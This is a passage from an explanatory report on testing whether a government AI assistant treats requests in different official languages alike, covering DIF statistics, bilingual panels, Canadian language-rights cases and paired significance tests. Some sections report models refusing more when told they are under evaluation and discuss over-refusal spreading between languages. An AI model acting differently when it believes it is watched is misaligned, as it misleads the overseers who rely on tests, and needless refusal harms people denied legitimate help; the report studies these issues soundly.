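A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, converts the ratio to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The result here is about −1.09, and the minus sign means the question is harder in French.

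ETS uses the number to sort questions into three categories, as Zieky (2003) explains in *A DIF Primer*. A question falls into category A, little or no difference, if the number's absolute value is below 1.0 or the number is not significantly different from zero. It falls into category C, the most serious, if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other questions fall into category B. The cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89.

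With 400 test takers, the difference in the example is only just significant (p ≈ 0.04), so the question is in category B. With 200 test takers and the same percentages, p would be about 0.18 and the question would be in category A, even though it would be just as much harder in French. A question may therefore be in category A only because too few people took the test.

DIF is a difference between groups that remains after test takers are matched by ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call an ordinary gap between groups "impact". Suppose that in both languages half of the lower scorers and 80% of the higher scorers get a question right, but 150 of the 200 French test takers are lower scorers, compared with 100 of the 200 English test takers. Overall, 65% of the English group and 57.5% of the French group would answer correctly. After matching, the odds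 ratio would still be 1, because test takers of equal ability do equally well in both languages.

DIF does not prove that a question is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. It would still be fair on a licensing exam for nurses if all nurses ought to know the answer. Matching people by their test scores is also somewhat circular, because the test may contain biased questions. ETS reduces this problem by running the analysis once, removing the questions with high DIF values from the matching score and running it again.

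Even so, the method cannot detect a fault that affects all the questions equally. If every French question is slightly too hard, every French speaker's total will be slightly too low, and the matching will hide the problem. A tester can therefore use DIF analysis to find bad questions, but not to show that a model is consistent. An assistant that refused more often in French across the board might show no DIF on any single request, because the matching would have removed the difference the government was looking for.

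### One model is not a population

All of these statistics also assume many test takers who differ from one another, but a government usually wants to test one model. Asking the model the same question 100 times shows how often it gives each answer, though this is more like questioning one person 100 times than questioning 100 people. Researchers have tried several ways to solve this problem.

One approach is to use many models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models a set of translated mathematics problems and 103 models a set of translated exam questions. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the exam questions showed significant DIF compared with the English originals. The mathematics comparison covered ten languages, including French, and at least 34% of the problems showed significant DIF in each. The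 average shift in difficulty on the mathematics problems was 1.14 logits (units of log odds). *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives a rate of 2.35 delta units per logit, which makes the shift about 2.7 on the ETS scale, far above the cut-off for category C.

These figures are a strong reason not to assume that a translated benchmark is equivalent to the original, but they don't show that the translations were bad. When French-speaking pupils find a question unusually hard, the tester suspects the question, because the pupils can read French. A model may have trouble because it learned little from texts in that language. The rates were highest in Swahili and Telugu, which fits either bad translation or too little training text.

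Matching is also difficult because a model's ability changes with the language. Dhar and colleagues therefore aligned the scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. This is sensible, but it could miss a problem common to all the questions. Their models were also all small, with under 20 billion parameters. Models on public leaderboards are often retrained versions of one another, so 102 models provide less information than 102 independent test takers would. A government could still use such a pool to decide which translations to recheck.

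Another substitute is to word each question in several ways and see whether switching languages changes the answers more than rephrasing does. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French. Then they repeated it with new machine translations of the English, and again with paraphrases made by machine-translating each version into German and back.

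Changing the translation made little difference overall. In the original run, 13 gaps between languages were robust, meaning they did not depend on a handful of statements, and 12 of these held up with the new translations. Paraphrasing had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but this gap disappeared with the paraphrases. Rewording the English statements moved four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right, although the researchers ran the two versions in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the movement. A tester with only one wording per language could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of language.

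Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked every statement for changes of meaning in Spanish before looking at any answers, and flagged ten. Leaving those out did not reverse any of the robust gaps between Spanish and English. Checking first matters because a tester who has seen the results will be tempted to find fault with the statements that produced an unwelcome gap.

Researchers can also have one model play many people. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 generated 2,000 fictional people and a short personality questionnaire was scored for each. The answers grouped into traits much as human answers do. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) proposes the stricter test of whether simulated and real answers meet the levels of measurement invariance. Such simulations might help someone draft a questionnaire, but they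 are a poor check on its translation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) notes that simulated respondents add a second translation problem, since a model trained mainly in English may be answering a survey in Lithuanian, for instance.

Assigning a model an identity also changes the behaviour being tested. In the Political Compass experiment, Qwen-2.5 showed no robust gap between languages when it answered without an assigned identity. When the researchers had it answer as a supporter of each of five Argentine political camps, gaps appeared for four. Someone who asks a government assistant about fentanyl patches gets its normal behaviour, so the test should measure that. For most governments, several wordings of each question will be more useful than thousands of invented citizens.

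### Asking bilingual people

None of these substitutes shows whether the two versions mean the same thing to human readers. The most direct test is to ask people who know both languages, and He and van de Vijver include bilingual samples among their remedies for bias.

In a simple design, the tester recruits fluent bilinguals and gives each person a random half of the questions in English and the rest in French. Since the same group of people answers both versions, general differences of opinion between English and French speakers should not affect the result. Suppose 55% of the bilinguals agree with a statement in English and 80% agree in French. If a model shows a similar gap, the cause is probably the question rather than the model. If the bilinguals answer both versions alike and the model does not, the model is the most likely cause.

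This works directly for value judgments. Requests that a model might refuse need a different task, because people don't refuse requests the way an assistant does. The bilinguals can instead say what they think the writer wants and rate how much harm an answer could do. A tester can then compare their responses across the two versions.

The panel has to be fairly large, because a small one will find only serious translation faults. With 100 answers to each version of a question that splits people evenly, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between the versions, and will produce a gap of more than 14 about one time in twenty.

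Bilingual people are also unusual readers. In Canada they are much more likely to have French as their first language, as Côté's figures for lawyers and judges suggest. They may hold slightly different views depending on the language they are using, so a gap between their answers in the two languages would not prove that the question is faulty. They may also understand a bad translation that other readers would not. A bilingual person in Montreal could read "disposer des timbres" and recognize the English "dispose of", while someone who mostly uses French would be puzzled. A pretest should therefore include people who mostly use one language, where they exist. This is hardly possible with Romansh because nearly all adult speakers also know German, but that also means a bilingual panel there closely resembles the people who will use the service.

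A more basic objection is that human reactions may be the wrong standard for a machine. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a personality test may lack measurement invariance between people and language models. In that case, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have personalities at all. A questionnaire that measures the same thing in French and English speakers could still measure something else in a model.

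This is a good reason not to read a model's answers as a personality profile. It is a much weaker objection to the bilingual control, which only has to show that two requests mean the same thing to the people who make them.

### Using texts that already exist in every language

A tester can avoid some of this work by starting from texts that the state has issued in all its official languages, such as statutes, benefit guides and the Swiss voting booklets that some researchers already use. Drafters, translators or officials have usually compared the versions, often with more time and expertise than a testing team has. This is useful because even national AI safety institutes have run into translation problems when testing models in several languages. The government has also told the public that it can rely on any of the versions, so it cannot easily blame a bad result on the translation. The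 Multilingual European Value Survey uses human translations of survey questions instead of official texts.

Testers still need to check official texts, because versions that are equally authentic in law can differ, as the phrase missing from the French text in *Daoust* shows. Many official documents are also on the web, so a model may have seen them in training and may repeat a familiar passage instead of applying it. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing recent documents or asking about a new situation.

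People also don't write to a government assistant in the style of a statute. A reasonable compromise is to take the facts and key terms from the official versions and have a translation team write a short, ordinary question around them in each language. For the question about the patches, official advice on returning unused medicines would probably have supplied a better French verb.

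## Which differences between languages should count as a failure?

Once a tester has shown that two requests mean the same thing, any remaining difference between the answers comes from the model or from chance. Some differences are harmless, such as when a French answer about the fentanyl patches addresses the resident as "vous", runs a little longer and adds the number of a French-speaking pharmacist. Counting these differences as inconsistency would fail every model, but the tester can't excuse every difference as cultural either, since then no model could fail.

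### The strict view

On the strict view, a government assistant owes every user the same substance, whichever official language they write in. The argument has three premises:

1. There is one law and one state, so a question about either has one answer.
2. Speakers of each official language are entitled to the same service.
3. The language of a request has no bearing on its merits.

In law, hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Sullivan calls it "unthinkable" to have one law for English speakers and another for French speakers. In *Khosa*, a case about whether the Federal Court "may" grant relief, Justice Ian Binnie wrote that judges could not be seen to apply a provision differently depending on which version they read. Where federal law varies within Canada, it varies by province rather than by language.

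The premise is much weaker outside the law. A government may have a policy on supervised drug-consumption sites, but it doesn't require citizens to agree with it, so there is no official answer that the assistant owes both language groups. Both groups can still expect the assistant to treat the question the same way.

In law, the second premise covers only those federal offices that have to serve the public in both languages. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat includes every institution's head office among them, and a national web assistant probably falls under the same duty. This holds even if the institution rents the model from a company, because according to the Government of Canada's *Analytical Grid (Substantive Equality)*, a checklist for federal departments, an institution remains responsible when a third party delivers a service on its behalf. For a language with weaker rights,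 such as Romansh, the premise covers only the services that the state offers in that language.

The third premise has an exception, because language carries some information about the person asking. Quebec runs its own public pension plan, and most Canadians who write in French live in Quebec. If someone asks in French when they can start drawing a pension and doesn't mention a province, a model that assumes Quebec will be right more often than not, but it will misinform a French speaker in Moncton. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Whether the pension question is in French or English, the assistant should ask where the person lives or explain both Quebec's plan and the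 one for the rest of Canada.

### The case for adaptation

Critics of the strict view reply that requiring "the same substance" in every language often means requiring the majority's. Bui and colleagues describe this dispute in medicine, where most multilingual tests pair translated questions with the original answer key and count any departure from it as an error.

One example is a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. Researchers graded its answers with HealthBench, a set of medical scoring rubrics that did not suit India. Although the answers were appropriate for India, the chatbot lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

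Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. They asked whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Medical professionals were divided, and 65% of those in Germany chose consistency, compared with 43% in the United States. Researchers in language technology had no clear preference in any of the three countries.

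The survey is a weak guide to what a government should do. It offered only two positions, so it can't show whether people wanted different medical content or just a different way of explaining it. Bui and colleagues also point out that no one has tested which approach leaves patients better off. They put the same question to 11 language models, and the answers depended on the language. When playing medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time in English and 69% in German.

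Most of the examples in this debate compare countries. Within one state, the best argument for adapting answers to the user's language is that language groups sometimes have their own institutions. Ontario has French-language school boards, so an assistant asked in French about enrolling a child in Ottawa can reasonably mention a French-language school first. It should still mention the English-language ones, because a parent who writes in French may prefer them.

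Different politeness conventions are another good reason for answers to differ. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of Claude in six languages, raises the possibility that speakers of French, German or Romanian get answers that follow English conventions. A test that required French answers to be as informal as English ones would give developers a reason to make this problem worse.

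Differences in average values between language groups are the weakest reason, since they show so little about the person asking.

### Equal service in Canadian law

Canadian courts have used the idea of substantive equality to deal with a similar dispute. Formal equality means treating everyone identically, while substantive equality means giving everyone service of equal quality, which may require some differences. The idea also applies outside language law. According to a Government of Canada paper on *Andrews*, a leading equality case, identical treatment can often produce serious inequality.

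The main language case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Beaulac* (1999). Jean Victor Beaulac, whose first language was French, faced a murder charge in British Columbia and asked for a judge and jury who spoke both official languages. A judge refused, and the court convicted him after a trial in English. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because he spoke English well enough.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Bastarache, writing for the majority, held that bilingual courts must provide "equal access to services of equal quality", and that Beaulac's ability to speak English was irrelevant. Even a fair trial in English would not have satisfied his language rights. The state could not treat his request as a favour, as though Canada had one primary official language and accommodated the other, or deny it because it was administratively inconvenient.

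By this reasoning, a government can't defend a bad French answer by pointing out that the user could have asked in English, even though many users could have. The Court cited 1996 census figures showing that 84% of French speakers outside Quebec were bilingual. Bui and colleagues mention a study of health questions that concluded it was "Better to Ask in English", which may be sensible advice from a friend but would be a poor answer from a federal department.

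*Beaulac* partly supports both sides of the argument about adaptation. Bastarache wrote that a public service should respond to a person's linguistic and cultural identity, but he said that courts should not investigate which culture is dominant in someone's life. People may have two mother tongues, or use one language at work and another at home, and this can change when they marry or find a new job. The accused chooses a language, and the court checks only that they can instruct a lawyer and follow the proceedings in it. A model that infers someone's beliefs because they write in French makes the kind of assumption the Court avoided.

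Ten years later, the Court decided *DesRochers*, which York University's *SCC Provides Guidance on Language Equality* (2009) summarises. Industry Canada, a federal department, used a local corporation to deliver economic development services in Ontario's Huronia region. French speakers there had created their own organisation because they found the corporation's services in French inadequate.

Justice Louise Charron, writing for a unanimous Court, held that identical services would not always produce substantive equality. Sometimes the content has to differ, depending on the nature and purpose of the service. This programme was supposed to adapt to local communities, so if the corporation involved the English-speaking majority in planning it, the corporation had to involve the French-speaking minority too.

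Charron also wrote that the Official Languages Act does not require any minimum level of quality, and that different results for the two language groups do not necessarily mean the government has broken it. The Court found that the gap in results in Huronia did not show unequal service. A tester should therefore compare what the assistant tells French and English speakers, not outcomes such as how many in each group win their appeals.

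Under the Government of Canada's grid for applying *DesRochers*, a department first asks whether a service is for a community rather than individuals, depends on regional characteristics, involves a continuing relationship or needs the public's participation. For issuing passports, all four answers are no, so the same service will do for everyone. If any answer is yes, the department asks whether the minority has different needs. A job-search workshop might need to spend more time on basic literacy for one group, or move online because the group's members live further apart.

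Most questions to a government assistant are like a passport application in that one person wants one piece of information, so the strict standard suits most of what the assistant does, even under a doctrine that allows adaptation. Where the grid calls for changes, officials find out what the minority needs, decide what to change and document it. Nobody takes these steps when a model gives French speakers a shorter list of options because of its training.

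A reasonable test is to count a difference in substance as a failure unless the responsible officials chose it in advance, based on users' needs, and recorded their reason.

### A standard for each behaviour

The test needs a more specific form for refusals, value judgments and legal advice.

| Behaviour | What must be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Whether the model helps, and how much | Wording, tone, local contacts |
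| Value judgments | The position or, if the model takes none, its even-handedness | Tone and examples, as long as they don't favour a side |
| Legal advice | The rule, the outcome and any important warning | Tone, examples, the language version quoted |

Partial help makes it harder to judge whether a model has made "the same decision" about refusing in two languages. Suppose the assistant tells the English-speaking resident to take the patches to a pharmacy, but tells the French-speaking one only that medicines can be dangerous and that a professional can advise them. The second answer isn't a refusal, but it helps about as little as one. A tester should distinguish at least between full help, partial help and no help, and count any change in category between languages as a difference.

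The standard also applies when the model is too helpful. If it explains in French but not in English how to hide income from the tax authorities, it is failing to apply one policy, even though French speakers have not received worse service in the usual sense. The cause of a difference doesn't affect whether it counts as a failure. A refusal in Romansh counts whether it comes from confusion or from uneven safety training, though the two need different repairs.

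*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) states a strict standard for value judgments: a model should not change its stance on a subjective cultural topic merely because the language changes, provided the user's stated identity is the same. On disputed policies, a government assistant should usually take no stance and present the main arguments fairly. But the state is not neutral about everything. If someone asks whether employers should be free to reject applicants because of their race, the assistant can say no, and it should do so in every language. On either kind of question, a model fails if it takes a side in English but stays neutral in French.

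Letting examples vary between languages can slant the answers in ways that are easy to miss. An English answer about supervised consumption sites might mention overdose deaths prevented in Vancouver, while the French one mentions neighbours' complaints in Montreal. These answers would push readers in opposite directions, even if both examples were accurate and both answers were polite and called the issue controversial. A tester can check for this by translating the examples, swapping them between the answers and asking readers whether the balance has changed.

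Legal advice has to apply the same rule and reach the same outcome in each language. An assistant might correctly tell an Ontario tenant in English that she can stay in her apartment, and tell her the same in French while citing the law of France. The French answer is a wrong-jurisdiction answer, meaning one that applies the law of another place where people speak the same language. The outcomes agree only by chance, and the same error could give another tenant the wrong advice.

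*Daoust* is a harder case. Before the Supreme Court's decision, a model asked whether merely buying supposedly stolen goods counted as laundering would have answered yes if it relied on the English text and no if it relied on the French. Each answer would have been faithful to an authentic version of the law, but after the decision the correct answer in both languages was no. The standard therefore has to be the law as courts apply it. Where no court has resolved a difference between the versions, the model should tell the user about the difference in both languages.

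### Which answer should stand?

When two answers conflict, a tester still has to decide which one to correct. The shared meaning rule doesn't automatically favour either language, but it can remove advice that both answers should include. Suppose the assistant tells English speakers to take the fentanyl patches to a pharmacy and to keep them away from children, since even a used patch can contain enough of the drug to kill a child. The French answer mentions only the pharmacy. Because the two answers share only that advice, the rule would remove the warning from the English answer, when the tester should add it to the French one.

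The rule's check against the legislature's intent can't correct this, because no legislature approved either answer. The nearest substitute is the government's guidance on unused medicines. If that guidance contains the warning, a tester should add the warning to the French answer. But then the guidance has settled the matter, and the tester didn't need to look for a common meaning.

The rule works no better when one answer is vague and the other is clear. The clear version of a statute was carefully drafted, but a model can state a made-up deadline just as clearly. If the English answer says that an appeal deadline "depends on the decision" and the French one says "60 days", the French answer's clarity is not evidence that it is correct.

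Overlap between two answers also doesn't make either one correct. Suppose the English answer gives people 30 days to appeal and the French one gives them 90. Someone who appeals within 30 days complies with both, but 30 days is not a safe common meaning. If the real limit is 90 days, an English speaker who asks on day 40 will give up a valid appeal. Both versions of a statute express something the legislature enacted, whereas at least one of these answers is wrong.

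Sullivan's view that the state should bear the consequences of its own mistakes is one part of the legal debate that does transfer well to a government's AI assistant. The government could, for instance, accept a late appeal from someone who relied on a wrong date the assistant gave. This would protect the person, but the government would still have to work out how to correct the answer.

There are three obvious ways to choose an answer: follow the majority language, follow the more cautious answer or ask a person to decide.

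Following the majority language takes the least work, because developers usually test most thoroughly in English. A government could even translate every French question into English, have the model answer it and translate the answer back, so that the two services would agree more often. But this would make English the primary language in practice, which is hard to reconcile with *Beaulac*, and any mistake in English would reach French speakers too. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 also suggests that the English answer is not always the more helpful one.

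Using the more cautious answer in every language is a sensible temporary choice when a mistake could cause serious and irreversible harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. As a general rule, it would spread over-refusal from one language to others. If the assistant refuses the question about the patches only in French, the rule would make it refuse in English too, and more people would leave a dangerous drug in the bathroom cabinet. It is also unclear which of the two appeal deadlines is the cautious answer. The shorter one protects people who have not yet appealed but discourages those who think they are too late.

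Having a person decide is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of the three options that involves checking which answer is right. Someone who reads both languages, or two people working together, can compare the answers with the official source and correct either or both. On a political question, they may decide that the assistant should take neither position. Human review is impractical for every live conversation but feasible for conflicts found in a test. Until someone has decided, the assistant can direct people to an official page or phone line in their language.

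### Why agreement is not enough

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different answers in them. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* gives the example of a model that scores 60% in each language but fails on entirely different questions. If the languages were English and French, then out of 100 questions the model would answer 20 correctly in both, 40 only in English and 40 only in French. The scores would be equal, but on 80 questions speakers of one language would get a correct answer and speakers of the other a wrong one.

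Answers can also agree across languages and still be wrong. The same paper notes that a model that gives the same invented answer in both languages is perfectly consistent. So is one that gives an American answer in every language to a user who says they are from Mexico. A Canadian assistant that gave the American poison-control number in both English and French would pass a consistency test, even though the number wouldn't help the people who called it.

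A bias that appears in both languages is harder to notice than a wrong number. Quebec's secularism law bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. An assistant might describe it in both languages purely as a question of individual religious freedom, which is the more common framing in English Canada. Its answers would match, but both would leave out the argument about the neutrality of public institutions that many French-speaking Quebecers make. Comparing the answers can't reveal this omission, so a tester would need readers from both language groups to judge whether each answer is fair.

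Consistency is also harder with more than two languages. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), which tests models on questions about Asian cultures, found that agreement fell sharply as the number of languages grew, and that strong agreement between pairs did not guarantee agreement across all of them. For example, suppose a model is tested in the eleven official languages of the Northwest Territories, and its answer in each language differs from its answer in the other ten on a different 5% of yes-or-no questions. Its answers in any two languages will then match on 90% of the questions, but its answers in all eleven will match on only 45%.

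A government can make an assistant more consistent by making it worse, for instance by having it refuse in English a request it had refused only in French. That change might satisfy the Official Languages Act, because under *DesRochers* equal quality is a comparison with no minimum level. A government that wants a useful assistant therefore has to set a minimum standard for each language, and test for that as well as for agreement between languages.

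## How is the comparison run, graded and separated from chance?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a tester asks an assistant about fentanyl patches once in English and once in French, and gets help only in English, the refusal may have come from the language, the wording of the French question or chance. To tell these causes apart, the tester needs many requests, several tries at each, and a measure of how much the answers vary within one language.

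### Running the test

Suppose a government wants to know whether its assistant refuses legitimate requests more often in French than in English. A translation team prepares 400 paired prompts and checks that the two versions match. Before anyone sees an answer, the testers write down how they will grade the answers and how large a gap they will treat as negligible.

The testers then hold everything except the language constant, including the model version, its background instructions and its access to government web pages. Each request starts a new conversation. They alternate between languages instead of running English on Monday and French on Tuesday, because a company may update a rented model overnight. Even a limit on answer length can skew the comparison, because it might cut off a final warning only in the longer French version.

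Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Researchers often set it to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely next word. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it can distort the result. At zero, the model might never refuse a request that it normally refuses 45% of the time, and might always refuse one that it normally refuses 55% of the time. A government should therefore test at the temperature its service uses.

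Testers should also avoid telling the model that it is being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. With the note, the models refused harmful requests about as often in the Indian languages as in English, so a tester who used it would have missed a real gap. The note also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English.

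An explicit note is a stronger signal than most tests give, but a long run of dangerous-sounding requests might also reveal that the model is being tested. Testers can mix in ordinary questions and send everything through the public page that residents use.

### How much do answers vary within one language?

To measure ordinary variation, the testers send each prompt at least twice and write a second phrasing of it in each language. Suppose they get these results:

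| Comparison | Requests with different outcomes |
|---|---|
| Same English wording, two runs | 6% |
| Same French wording, two runs | 6% |
| Two English wordings | 7% |
| English and French | 7.5% |

The outcome changes for 6% of requests even when the testers change nothing, so the change in one request in 13 (about 8%) shown in the last row can't all be attributed to switching languages.

To find how much of the 7.5% is left to explain, let e be the probability that the model refuses a particular request in English, and f the probability that it refuses the French version. One English run and one French run differ with probability e(1 − f) + f(1 − e). Two English runs differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and two French runs with probability 2f(1 − f). Subtracting the average of the two same-language probabilities from the cross-language probability leaves (e − f)².

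The extra disagreement between languages is therefore the squared difference between the two refusal probabilities, averaged over all the requests. Here it is 1.5%. That could mean that the model always refuses six of the 400 requests in one language and never in the other, or that its refusal probabilities differ a little on many requests. Rewording the English adds one percentage point, so changing the language adds only about half a point more than rewording does.

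Even that conclusion may be too strong. In a test of 400 requests, 6% is 24 disagreements and 7.5% is 30, and chance could easily produce a difference of six.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. Chance produces English-only refusals about as often as French-only ones. If nearly all the disagreements went against French speakers, the government would have a problem even if there were no more disagreements than chance would produce.

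### Comparing the pairs

Suppose the testers take one run of each prompt and count the outcomes in pairs.

| | Refused in French | Answered in French |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused in English** | 60 | 10 |
| **Answered in English** | 20 | 310 |

The model refuses 70 requests in English (17.5%) and 80 in French (20%), a gap of 2.5 points. The outcome differs for 30 pairs (7.5%), but the gap in the totals is smaller because the 10 requests refused only in English offset 10 of the 20 refused only in French.

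McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 30 pairs that disagree, since the other 370 give no hint as to which language fares worse. If language made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the split would usually be close to 15 and 15. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

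(20 − 10)² ÷ (20 + 10) = 3.33

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the test does not show a difference.

Different versions of McNemar's test can disagree in borderline cases. An "exact" version gives p ≈ 0.10 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one much too conservative. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it gives p ≈ 0.07 here.

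Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the testers had treated the 400 English and 400 French answers as unrelated samples, p would have been above 0.3. Even with pairing, a test of 400 pairs would detect the gap slightly less than half the time if the model's true rates were those in the table. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 940 pairs.

Repeated runs add information, but the testers can't count five runs of 400 pairs as 2,000 pairs. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the five results are not independent. Garg and colleagues handled a similar problem with a regression that groups all the responses to one original prompt. A simpler method is to subtract the share of English runs refused from the share of French runs refused for each pair, then analyse the 400 differences.

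### Showing that two languages are equivalent

A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the assistant treats the two languages alike. With only 40 pairs and the same percentages, p would be about 0.56, so a government could "find no difference" by running a small test. Medical researchers often make the mistake of claiming equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports that investigated or concluded that treatments were equivalent, and 59 of them made this mistake.

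To show equivalence, the testers set an equivalence margin, the largest gap between languages that they will accept as negligible. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fits the data reasonably well, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. By convention they use a 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap as large as the margin against French and one to rule out a gap that large against English.

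Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give the variance of a paired gap. Its square root is the standard error, which for the example is:

√[(0.025 + 0.05 − 0.025²) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36 points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the 2.5-point gap, from about 0.3 to 4.7 points. The testers could claim equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, because the true gap might be 4. The interval excludes zero even though McNemar's test found no significant difference, because a 90% interval corresponds to a 10% threshold and the test used 5%.

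The result here depends on the margin, so the government has to choose it beforehand and be able to defend it. If the gap is 3 percentage points, the model refuses 3,000 more requests in French than in English for every 100,000 like those in the test.

Hengelbrock and colleagues asked a one-sided question, whether hospital ward rounds by video were no worse than rounds in person. A government could likewise test only whether French speakers fare worse. If the languages have equal status, though, it should test for differences in both directions.

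If the true gap is zero and 7.5% of pairs disagree, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points requires about this many pairs:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.075 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 710

If the true gap is 1 point, well inside the 3-point margin, the number rises to about 1,160. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples the size of the test.

Running each prompt several times reduces the number of pairs needed. In the earlier example, 6 of the 7.5 points of disagreement came from randomness between runs. Averaging five runs of each prompt cuts those 6 points to 1.2, which lowers the number of pairs needed from 710 to about 260. The testers would grade 2,600 answers instead of 1,420 but translate far fewer requests. That is probably worthwhile for a language like Gwich'in, where qualified translators are scarce.

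### Testing many languages at once

The Northwest Territories has eleven official languages, so comparing English with each of the others on refusals, value judgments and legal advice would take 30 tests. Even if language made no difference, a 5% significance threshold would produce one or two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be nearly 80% if the tests were independent.

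The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The testers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose tests in four languages give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.045. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass and the third fails, so the fourth fails too, even though it is below 0.05. Only the first would pass under the Bonferroni correction.

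Garg and colleagues used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons across 24 combinations of model and language. The safety-test note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24, and 23 of the increases remained significant after the correction.

Any correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, and a missed gap leaves one group with worse service. A false alarm means the government has to run another round of tests. It therefore seems sensible to retest with new prompts whenever an uncorrected p-value is below 5%, and to announce a difference only if it holds after the correction or in the retest.

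A government that wants to claim equivalence in every language does not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each language has to pass its own test, but it does need more pairs. With 710 pairs per language and no true gaps, each of the ten comparisons has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all ten pass is only about 11% if they are independent. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,300 pairs per language.

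### Who grades the answers?

These calculations assume someone has labelled the answers correctly. Graders should not know which version of the model they are grading or what another grader decided. They can't be blind to the language, though, because they have to read it. If one team grades the English answers and another the French ones, a stricter French team will make the French service look worse. It is better for bilingual graders to mark a random mix of both, without seeing both answers from a pair together.

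With thousands of answers, testers usually give most of the work to a judge model and check a sample by hand. They often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If almost every answer in a sample is a non-refusal, two graders will agree on most answers by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is only 0.5 when graders agree on 90% of answers and would have agreed on 80% by chance.

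Judge models' reliability varies considerably by language. Garg and colleagues had a native speaker check 320 refusal labels in each Indian language. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of them but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The checkers could see the judge's label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked a sample of GPT-4o's safety labels in South Asian languages and reached a kappa of about 0.64. In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of the judge's labels on African-language answers. But *AfriGuard*'s own refusal detector gave higher refusal rates in African languages than a baseline detector did, perhaps because it could read longer texts.

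The language of the judge's instructions also affects its scores. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judge models in 27 languages, mostly for texts written by people. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave the same texts by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. They also cite an experiment in which Fu and Liu had judges score parallel texts in 25 languages. The judges' scores were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and larger judge models were no more consistent.

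Researchers often check the judge only in the language where it is least likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual research. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Mendonca and colleagues, for instance, built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

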